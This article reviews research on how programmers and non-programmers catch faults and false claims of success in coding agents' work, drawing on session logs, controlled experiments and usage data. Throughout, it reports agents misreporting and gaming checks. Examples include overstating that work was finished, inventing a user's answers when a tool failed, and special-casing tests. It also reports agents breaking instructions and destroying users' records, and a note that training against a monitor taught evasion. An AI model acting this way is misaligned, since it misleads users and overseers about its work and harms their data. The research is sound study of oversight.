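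In 38.3% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27.0% it had misread what the developer wanted. False reports were the third most common type at 22.6%, ahead of incorrect code at 17.8%. An episode could belong to more than one type. In one false report, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the whole chain worked. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it.

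Programmers complained more often about an agent's account of its work than about plain errors in the code. This may be partly because a developer can fix a small mistake in her editor in less time than it takes to describe it, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count misses such fixes. Developers are more likely to comment when an agent violates an instruction or falsely claims success.

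*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, gives some support that does not depend on published logs. In the survey, 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. These answers rely on memory, though, so they leave out false claims that developers never discovered.

Complaints became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026. Tang and colleagues' fitted line falls by roughly 0.12 complaints per user message over those fifteen months, a large drop given that code-editor sessions averaged 0.13 over the whole period. Part of the drop may come from a change in the sample, because later months contain more command-line sessions, in which users hand over bigger jobs and complain less often (0.05 per message). The share of complaints that concerned false reports grew over the same period. This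 growth is statistically significant for all sessions together, but not for editor or command-line sessions alone. The changing mix of sessions probably explains some of it, since false reports make up a larger share of complaints on the command line.

The share of complaints about false reports can also rise while their number falls. If total complaints halved and the share about false reports rose from 20% to 30%, the number about false reports would fall by a quarter. Fewer complaints may not mean fewer faults, because developers who have stopped checking the assistant's work notice fewer of them.

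The study's log shows the problem resolved in only 9.3% of episodes. The outcome of the other 90.7% is unknown, mostly because people seldom tell an agent that its fix worked. Of the visible resolutions, 91.5% came after the developer corrected the agent, 3.0% came after the agent corrected itself unprompted, and the rest came after the developer took over. The 3.0% figure shows that once a programmer had a complaint, the agent rarely fixed the problem without being told. It doesn't measure how often agents find their own mistakes, because the study included an episode only if a developer had objected, which leaves out mistakes the agent fixed before anyone complained.

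Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes did the developer no harm beyond wasted effort and lost trust. In eleven episodes the damage was hard to undo. In one, an agent changed the settings of a cloud service and destroyed the records of existing users. They take the low rate of damage as a sign that developers were catching problems in time, and warn that this will be harder to sustain as agents do longer jobs unattended. That seems right for the faults in the study, but the study would not include damage from faults that nobody caught.

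### How a false report comes to light

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of the complaints about false reports and kept those in which the agent, when challenged, admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. They call these false reports "unfaithful" claims.

In their opening example, a user told an agent that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that the change ensured they would exist by the time other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors, and told the agent, which looked at the routine again. The routine worked through the database commands in chunks and discarded any chunk that opened with a comment, a note for human readers. Every chunk opened with a comment, so the routine had run without creating any tables.

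The agent had edited the code, and its edit did call the routine, but it had no evidence for the result it claimed. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues could classify, 69.3% overstated success in this way. The agent said that it had finished when a required part was missing, promised behaviour under conditions the code did not handle, or treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked. The remaining claims misstated what the agent had done or observed, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. The study kept only claims that a user had challenged and an agent had conceded, so the proportions may differ among false reports that were not challenged or conceded.

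In several of the cases, the user could see that something was wrong without reading the code closely. One agent tested a plugin in isolation, where it started in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Another agent reported that the number of open to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, and the user asked how that could be. The actual number was 10. A third said it had delivered a change, but the page where the user was waiting for it still showed conflicts. A lay user could have noticed most of these problems if she knew where to look.

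Expertise shows more clearly in users' follow-up messages, which gave the agent a starting point for diagnosis. One user reported rebuilding the program and trying it again on newly created data, which ruled out stale data as the cause. Another wrote that an automatic check was still failing and offered to move the session to a Windows machine, where the fault occurred.

Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to clear up a false report. The median was 3, and a tenth of cases took nine or more. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6, but this excludes the time users spent reading, thinking and testing between messages. Yang and colleagues had a model label the tone of users' messages and found dissatisfaction in 40% of those about a false report, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been with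 software that still didn't work rather than with the false report.

### How much goes unchallenged

The evidence so far depends on a user having objected. To avoid relying on objections, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that did not describe work or that they could not assess for scope. One researcher compared each of the remaining 435 reports with the log up to that point, and a second checked the result. They marked a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log could support. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

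The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. With a sample of that size, chance alone could shift the percentage by four or five points either way. They say the figure is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. Taking one report per session underweights long sessions. When a claim could not be settled, they kept the report in the total but did not count the claim as false, which lowers the percentage.

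The difference between this 37.2% and the 22.6% from Tang and colleagues is not meaningful, because the 22.6% is a share of complaints and the 37.2% is a share of reports, most of which may have drawn no complaint.

Counting both by session allows a rough comparison. If the 1,221 complaints that Yang and colleagues started with all came from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in the earlier study, there were 21 complaints per 100 sessions, so at most 21 sessions in 100 contained one. Among the sampled sessions, 37 in 100 contained a false claim in the one report the researchers read, and many probably contained other reports too. If the two sets of sessions are alike, at least two in five sessions with a false report had no recorded complaint about it.

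This estimate could be wrong because the samples may not match and the model that extracted the complaints will have missed some. More importantly, users may notice a false claim without challenging it, because they fix the problem themselves or don't care. One sampled report said that a list had infinite scrolling when it actually had a button to load more items. The researchers counted this as unfaithful, but a user who found the button might have been content with it. Yang and colleagues did not count how many of the 162 reports the users went on to challenge, which would have removed some of this uncertainty.

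Most of these false claims were probably not serious. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post from the research organisation Transluce, describes another study, which did not rely on user complaints. A language model read whole transcripts, including those in SWE-chat, and judged whether the agent had left the user with a better impression of its work than the evidence supported. The study found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A case counted as severe if the false claim had grave consequences, such as hiding an untested change to a live system, or if the agent had been flagrant about it. In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen answers came back empty. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. The user noticed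 because he could not remember being asked anything.

This threshold largely explains the gap between 1.8% and 37.2%. The higher figure is the better starting point for estimating how often programmers receive a false statement, and the lower one is better for estimating how often agents mislead in serious or blatant ways.

### Finding false reports without a complaint

Developers of coding agents need not rely on users to catch false claims in the agents' reports. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the log that came before it, picks out the claims that can be checked against the log, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with evidence. Its instructions draw on the types of false claim the researchers had found in the disputes. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and logs and only asked whether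 it could find any unfaithful claims.

They scored FaithDetector and the plain question on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, using macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision, the share of a checker's alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.1% and the plain question 80.4%. The published rates imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found about 421 of these and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain question found about 289 and raised 78.

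These results are good, but the researchers who designed the checker also wrote the labels it had to match, and they say the checker and labels may share errors. They tested it on SWE-chat, where they had also found the patterns it looks for. They also warn that training an agent against the checker might teach the agent to evade it, as happened with OpenAI's monitor. For counting false reports, though, the checker has an advantage over pushback because its count does not fall when users stop paying attention.

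### More complaints from better users

How often users push back also depends on how skilled they are at using AI. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, call a failure visible if the user notices and reacts, and invisible if she does neither and may even thank the assistant. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) applied this distinction to conversations with AI assistants and compared users by skill. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of conversations, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled had failures in 64% of conversations, and 22.1% of those failures were invisible.

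Multiplying these figures gives invisible failures in about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations and about 14% of the most skilled users'. Failures that the user at least partly noticed rose from about 3% of conversations in the least skilled group to about 50% in the most skilled. A developer who counted only complaints would conclude that the assistant served its most skilled users by far the worst. Those users may well have attempted harder tasks, which would raise their failure rate, but they also spoke up when something went wrong. Skill with AI is not the same as expertise in a field, so the comparison with programmers is loose. Still, if programmers behave like the skilled group, the pushback in half of SWE-chat prompts partly reflects how closely they watch the assistant.

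In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 57% said the same of dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete. When checking is this demanding, even programmers who watch closely will skip some of it, and the log won't show which parts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of experienced developers, points out that a prompt cannot reveal whether the developer later checked the application. A programmer who reads every changed line, finds nothing wrong and types "next" leaves the same log as one who types "next" without opening the file. Telling them apart takes an experiment in which the researchers planted the faults themselves.

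## How well do programmers detect hidden faults in controlled studies?

In two controlled studies from 2026 where the researchers knew which pieces of work were faulty, programmers missed at least half of the faults. They were about as confident when they missed a fault as when they caught one.

### Six small tasks and an unreliable agent

After their interviews about everyday use, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a laboratory study in which 36 people worked with a coding agent. All knew at least some Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each completed six short tasks involving functions that a gym's booking system might need. The agent wrote the function, and participants could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent about it. They could move on only after the code passed a set of automatic checks that they could not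 see.

The researchers decided in advance what code the agent would return first. Each participant received two correct solutions, two with a silent defect, and two that failed the checks and came with a comment naming the problem. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee a correct solution.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and the rate depended heavily on the defect.

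| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
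| Merge class tags, ignoring capitals | Brings the duplicates back when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The individual rates are rough because only about a dozen people did each task. But they range from 8% to 75%, so the 39% average depends as much on which faults the researchers chose as on the participants' skill. The refund fault breaks a rule everybody understands, that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. The fault in the class times is a one-character error, a "less than or equal to" sign where the task needed "less than". It shows only when one class ends at the exact moment the next begins, so participants have to think of testing that case.

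Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix (79%). On the class-times task, which 11 of 12 people got wrong, confidence still averaged 4.08.

Programmers with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects they met. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages correspond to about 2 of 12, 18 of 46 and 8 of 14. With samples this small, even if every attempt were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48% for beginners and from about 29% to 82% for advanced programmers. The trend across the three groups is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and it relies on programmers' ratings of their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

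### Where the checking broke down

Most participants who missed a fault had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23 attempts the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 attempts participants tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced output that exposed the fault. In five of those cases the participant didn't see what the output meant, and in four more the participant recognised the fault but failed to repair it.

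In about half the attempts, participants never saw evidence of the fault. Thinking of the right test is hard because many sensible tests pass. In the task about charges, a test with a cancelled charge seems reasonable but doesn't reveal the fault, while a test with a refund does. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't include mixed capitals, tested that requirement and saw the function fail. Another ran the test cases and the required checks and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Knowing which test is missing is a programming skill that may explain the advanced participants' advantage, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not break these stages down by skill.

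Attempts in which participants recognised the fault lasted 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the fault, so the difference overstates how much looking longer would help. Participants who fixed a fault also spent more of the task not typing (62% of the time, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

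Participants had some sense of how carefully they had worked. The sixteen who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a fault probably makes people feel thorough.

A visible failure may sharpen attention for a short time. One interviewee said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The published numbers are also inconsistent by one case, which matters in a group this small. Participants reportedly fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after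 a visible failure in the same round, which implies 14 fixes, but the two groups add up to 13.

Silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round had nearly the same rate, 39%. This similarity is only weak evidence against any effect, because everyone in the second round had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

Participants did two rounds of three tasks, and between rounds they saw how their solutions had done on fuller tests. The repair rate rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Participants checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. One participant, who had unexpectedly failed a task, suspected "a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain part of the improvement. Programmers don't normally get this kind of feedback on missed faults in ordinary work.

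### Judging a single line

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers only for a judgment, with no agent and no editing. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions written by a language model, each about what a short function returns. They saw the function and a description of what it should do, and had to decide whether the assertion was right.

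One function returns the values that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The incorrect assertion for this function kept the repeats from the first list, so it required two 1s. Only 10% of the participants who saw it recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

Across all the functions, participants approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They were not simply guessing, since guesses would have approved about half of each, but they leaned towards acceptance. If one assertion in ten were wrong and programmers judged at these rates, their review would only reduce the share of wrong assertions from 10% to about 7% of those approved, and about five out of six of the assertions they rejected would be correct.

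Participants' average confidence was close to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected an assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Because participants didn't have to repair anything, these times are better evidence than the laboratory timings that finding a fault takes longer than overlooking it.

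Ten more programmers thought aloud as they worked through five items each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had a counterexample, an input for which it fails. In 14 of those 18 cases, they were confirming a suspicion they already had. They only occasionally looked for a counterexample to an assertion that seemed fine. Participants relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 responses, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

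In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, some items came with a model-written comment describing in plain English what the assertion checked. These comments did not improve accuracy, even when they were exact, though the researchers had expected them to help. Comments that left out a condition made participants less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99). A coding agent's incomplete summary may likewise reassure the programmer without helping her judge the code.

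Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, Python skill or use of language models predicted accuracy. The gym tasks did show a trend across skill levels, but they tested a different ability. Knowing how to design a test can help a participant who has an editor and time to spare, whereas most people have little practice judging a single logical statement. Neither study included people who cannot program, so neither shows how much better programmers do than lay users.

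### Insecure code and paid reviewers

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people who used a much weaker assistant than today's wrote less secure code than people who worked without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. That assistant is long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about current tools, though the scan of published commits from 2026 suggests that agent-written code may still contain more weaknesses. The two experiments from 2026 also found misplaced confidence.

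One question from that study asks for a function that opens files only inside a folder named "/safedir". A later version of ChatGPT answered with code that checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. This plausible check also lets through files in a neighbouring folder named "/safedir_old". Careful reading is not enough to catch the fault unless the reader already knows how such checks go wrong.

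*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that human reviewers caught substantially fewer inserted faults than either ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to review code. To train and test CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle faults into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

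McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons, in order of importance, why contractors caught fewer inserted faults than the models. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of the software, and some faults were hard for anyone to spot. The contest did not favour the models, because contractors inserting a fault had to check that a model reviewer missed it at least one time in three, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule. But the models reported many more faults that did not exist than the contractors did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone and raised fewer false alarms than the model alone.

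McAleese and colleagues concluded that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. That claim is broader than their experiment, which used short pieces of code, and they also thought that some people could surely beat the models of the time. Since then, researchers have come to routinely use models as reviewers set up specifically to find faults, as in METR's screening of suspicious runs and the FaithDetector checker. A participant in the laboratory who asked an agent to "check" code it had written got a weaker review, though the agent's approval may have looked like a second opinion.

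### What maintainers reject

The programmers in these experiments judged code for projects they had never seen. METR (2026) came closer to ordinary professional work by recruiting four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three established open-source projects. They reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix real past problems in those projects. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores a fix by running tests on it, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without telling the reviewers which were which.

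The maintainers would have accepted only about half of the models' test-passing changes, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. They accepted just 68% of the changes that people had written, although all of those had previously been accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

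Reviewers' objections ranged from poor style to changes that broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem. Some of these changes had silent defects, which experts on the project caught after the tests had missed them. In a smaller review reported in METR's *Research Update* (2025), four changes by an agent passed every test the original programmers had written, but one lacked the core function it was supposed to add. None of the four was ready to use, and METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes each on average.

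These reviews show that project experts notice a lot that tests miss, but they don't give a detection rate. Nobody planted the faults, so nobody knows how many remained in the changes the maintainers accepted. A rejection doesn't always mean a fault, either. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes, though the projects had once accepted all of them. This suggests that reviewers differ in taste, or that standards have changed. Some conditions of the study favored detection and others hindered it. Maintainers earned a bonus if other reviewers rated their reviews highly, which few people get for checking an agent's work. But they lacked their usual automatic checks, and knowing that the changes had passed tests may have made them less suspicious. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and METR says that more recent ones might do better.

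### Misjudging their own speed

Experienced developers can also be wrong about how much an assistant helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers working on their own projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

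The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference AI made, and still did after months of using it. These were professionals with an average of five years on the project, and time is easier to measure than correctness. If they could misjudge how fast they had worked, it is less surprising that programmers misjudge whether they have found every fault.

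The slowdown probably no longer holds. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new recruits, but both margins of error include no change. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

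Self-reports are still hard to trust. In a survey published in May 2026, METR found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group of how much AI increased the value of their work. METR suspects this is because they remembered the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured.

### From the laboratory to a programmer's own project

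Programmers at work, unlike those in the laboratory, know the code and its unwritten rules and have to deal with the consequences of their changes. One participant in the gym tasks admitted making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". In METR's first trial, by contrast, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Another developer typically reviewed the finished work. This looks like close supervision, though the rejections also reflect how often the assistants of early 2025 were wrong.

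Other features of the laboratory made faults easier to find than they would be at work. Each task involved a single function, with a brief that listed every requirement. Real changes can span many files, and the fault may lie in how they fit together. McAleese and colleagues note that they did not test such faults. The participants wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked, so they knew they were being studied. The agent's first answer was also wrong in four of their six tasks, and a programmer whose agent is right nearly every time has much less reason to stay alert.

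It is unclear how these differences balance out, and the answer probably changes as agents improve. The session logs show that programmers catch many faults in real work, but nobody has planted faults in people's daily work on their own projects and counted how many got through. Habituation, the loss of attention after repeated success, could make even expert users' complaints a poor measure of progress. Suppose an agent leaves a hidden fault in 20 of every 100 tasks, and a programmer who keeps running into failures catches half of them. She can report ten faults, and the other ten get through. If a better agent leaves only five, but she has relaxed and catches one in eleven, the faults that get through fall by about 55%, while the faults she could report fall by about 95%. The exact figures mean little, because the two catch rates come from the small groups in the gym experiment.

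## What changes when people who cannot program use coding tools?

The programmers in the session logs and experiments could read the agent's code, whether or not they did. Coding agents now also have users who can't read code, and how programmers check an agent's work is a poor guide to how these users judge it.

### Who uses coding agents now

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both started in 2025 as tools for programmers. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) describes people with no programming background who used Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic then released Cowork, an easier version for people who do not program. Nolan says the company's strategy is to let technical customers try new abilities first, then offer them to the wider public. Programmers are good first testers for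 an agent that crashes or deletes things. But when a programmer reads the code and corrects a fault, the agent remains prone to that fault unless its developer learns of it from the log. Users who can't read the code will then receive the same fault uncorrected.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth were knowledge workers, people who work mainly with documents and data, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. By late July, OpenAI claimed 10 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work together, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The two figures are not comparable because the July one includes ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for multi-step tasks. Business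 Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions* describes a plan to bring Work's abilities into ordinary ChatGPT conversations, starting with selected users, who could then ask for a website in the same window where they ask questions.

Codex use among non-developers has grown very quickly, but from a small base. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 137 times as many non-developers use Codex through personal accounts as in August 2025, and 189 times as many through an organisation. Yet among people active on ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those with organisational accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that the adoption figures all come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

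None of these figures counts people who cannot program. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automatic classifier to label each request as software development, other work or personal use, and gave each user their most common label over 30 days. When they checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees, more than 90% of engineers were classified as developers. But this method also classifies someone who cannot program as a developer if they spend a month building an app with Codex, and it misses an engineer who uses Codex only for memos.

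Much of the new use produces no software. OpenAI says knowledge workers mainly make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, though some build small tools that once needed an engineer. Among OpenAI's own staff in business functions, more than a quarter of the work done with Codex was engineering or coding. Those employees have colleagues who can read the code, but a shopkeeper who builds her own ordering system usually has no such colleagues.

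### Success by occupation and by knowledge of the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Software workers were the largest group of users, so even people who could program left most of the decisions that require programming skill to Claude.

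Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. No researcher read the sessions. The model considered how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. Because the scale measures knowledge of the task, a senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if he tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

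The model also inferred the user's occupation from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary, which it could do in about 70% of sessions. Its instructions were not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer.

| Group | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions that changed code | 34% | 89% |
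| Other occupations, sessions that changed code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task, all sessions | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate users and above, all sessions | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers on sessions that changed code, and managers did slightly better. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Novices were compared with more expert users in the same broad occupational group, on sessions of the same kind, month, subject and estimated value. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, against 5–7% for everyone else.

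Anthropic tentatively concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming, and that success depends on how well a person understands the problem.

### Judging a tool by its results

If Anthropic is right, a person who knows her field can judge a tool by its results and has little need to read the code. An accountant can run a script on last month's books, which he has already reconciled by hand, and compare the results. Any difference means that either the script or his reconciliation is wrong. A programmer who wrote the same script from a short brief might never learn that an accounting rule has an exception.

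The experiments on programmers lend this some support. In the gym tasks, the silent defect that participants fixed most often was the one that ignored refunds, which people could recognise as wrong without knowing how to program. When programmers had only the code and a description, they approved about half of the incorrect assertions, so being unable to read code may be less of a disadvantage than it seems.

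Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* describes a less encouraging case. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update his five-year-old paper on voting by mail. With little prompting, the agent gathered new data, ran the analyses, produced figures and tables and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student, who audited the work by hand and found that the agent had missed some of the data it needed and put some in the wrong categories. Hall said the agent got a lot right but needed close supervision by an expert at the level of a PhD student.

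Hall knew the subject about as well as anyone could, since he had written the original paper. The errors became clear when somebody went back to the sources and redid part of the work. The accountant's check is easy because he already has the right answer for last month. In Hall's case, nobody had the right answer for the new years, which was the reason for running the agent.

### What counted as success

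A session counted as a verified success only if a model reading the transcript judged that the user had achieved her goal, and the transcript contained at least one hard sign of it. The signs were passing test suites, commits or pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that matched the work, and explicit confirmation from the user.

The special-casing leap-year function passes its tests, the agent can commit it, and a user who tries 2024 and sees "true" may well write "perfect, thanks". The model reading the transcript might detect the trick, because the transcript includes the code. It would be less likely to catch the careless version, which looks like an honest attempt.

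The signs of failure have the same weakness. They include errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and pushback from the user, but users do not push back on defects they have not noticed. Suppose a software engineer and a shop manager each run 100 sessions, and the agent leaves a silent defect in 20 of each person's sessions. The engineer notices 10 and the manager notices 2, and each has the agent fix those. All the sessions may look successful in the transcripts, but the engineer is left with 10 faulty programs and the manager with 18. These numbers are invented and the real difference may be much smaller, but transcripts alone cannot show it. Anthropic says it cannot measure real-world outcomes, including whether anyone went on to use the code.

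Managers' high score is a small example of the problem. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, but that they may also be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for, in which case the score would partly reflect how readily people acknowledge success.

The link between expertise and success comes partly from how the two are defined. A user who tells the agent what to verify gets a higher expertise rating, and an agent that verifies more produces more passing tests, which count as hard evidence of success. This can't fully explain the link, because the rate of at least partial success, which requires no hard evidence, also rose from 77% for novices to over 90% for everyone rated intermediate or higher. Novices who abandon a session are also easy to identify without relying on anyone's judgment of the result.

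People in "other occupations" may still know how to program. A biologist or a financial analyst may have written code for years, and those who have are probably more likely to take up Claude Code than colleagues who have not. The comparison shows that having a software job makes little difference to measured success among people who chose to use the tool. It is much weaker evidence about people with no coding experience.

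Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Better models probably account for some of this, and more people used the agent for writing and data analysis. The share would also fall if newer users notice fewer faults, and Anthropic's figures do not separate these causes.

### What using a program reveals

Suppose a physiotherapist has an agent build a booking site for her practice. She knows her patients, prices and timetable, and she tests the site by using it. The table lists invented faults, ordered roughly by how easily she would find them.

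| Fault in the booking site | What she sees when she tries it | What would bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| The "confirm" button is off the screen on a phone | The missing button, if she tries a phone | Her first test or a patient's call |
| The bill ignores her discount for six sessions | A wrong total | Working out one bill by hand |
| Two patients who click at the same moment both get the slot | Nothing, because she tests alone | Both patients turning up |
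| Appointments move by an hour when the clocks change | Nothing until that week | An empty waiting room |
| The site keeps a patient's notes after she asks for their deletion | The notes disappear from the page | Somebody looking in the database |
| A stranger can download the patient list | Nothing | A security researcher, or a thief |

She can judge the wrong total better than a programmer, who does not know about the discount. She would also recognise the double booking and the shifted appointments as faults on sight. But she would not think to test for them, as a programmer who has dealt with clock changes would. An experienced friend could give her a list of such tests in ten minutes, and perhaps another assistant could too.

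The physiotherapist will never find the last two faults by using the site as her patients do. She knows what the site should do for patients, but its security depends on how it responds to a stranger who ignores the buttons and sends requests straight to the database. A site that refuses such requests looks the same to her as one that grants them. In economists' terms, the layout of her site is a search good, the bill is an experience good, and the protection of the patient list remains a credence good however long she uses the site.

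Judging by their pushback in the session logs, programmers also miss some problems in the agent's code, but a programmer who suspects one can open the files and look for it. A physiotherapist who cannot program can ask the agent whether her site is secure, but she cannot check its answer by reading the code.

More knowledgeable users also have more to check when they delegate. In Anthropic's data, a novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. An expert in bookkeeping or physiotherapy who can steer the agent well therefore gets about five times as much output per prompt as a novice, much of it code she can't read.

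### Building without seeing the code

Anthropic's measure relies on evidence from inside the session. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had a person grade the finished product instead. They gave 100 students in Zurich an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 and hid the code. Students could see from a live stream that the agent was working, but the stream was blurred so that they could not read or copy anything. Each student explored a working sample application, described it to the agent, tried the result and asked for changes.

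The three tasks, all involving small web applications, were to copy an existing application, add features to one, and copy a toy program whose labels gave no hint of its purpose. Eight outside experts had proposed and rated the ideas for the first two tasks. One of the researchers scored each feature without knowing whose work it was.

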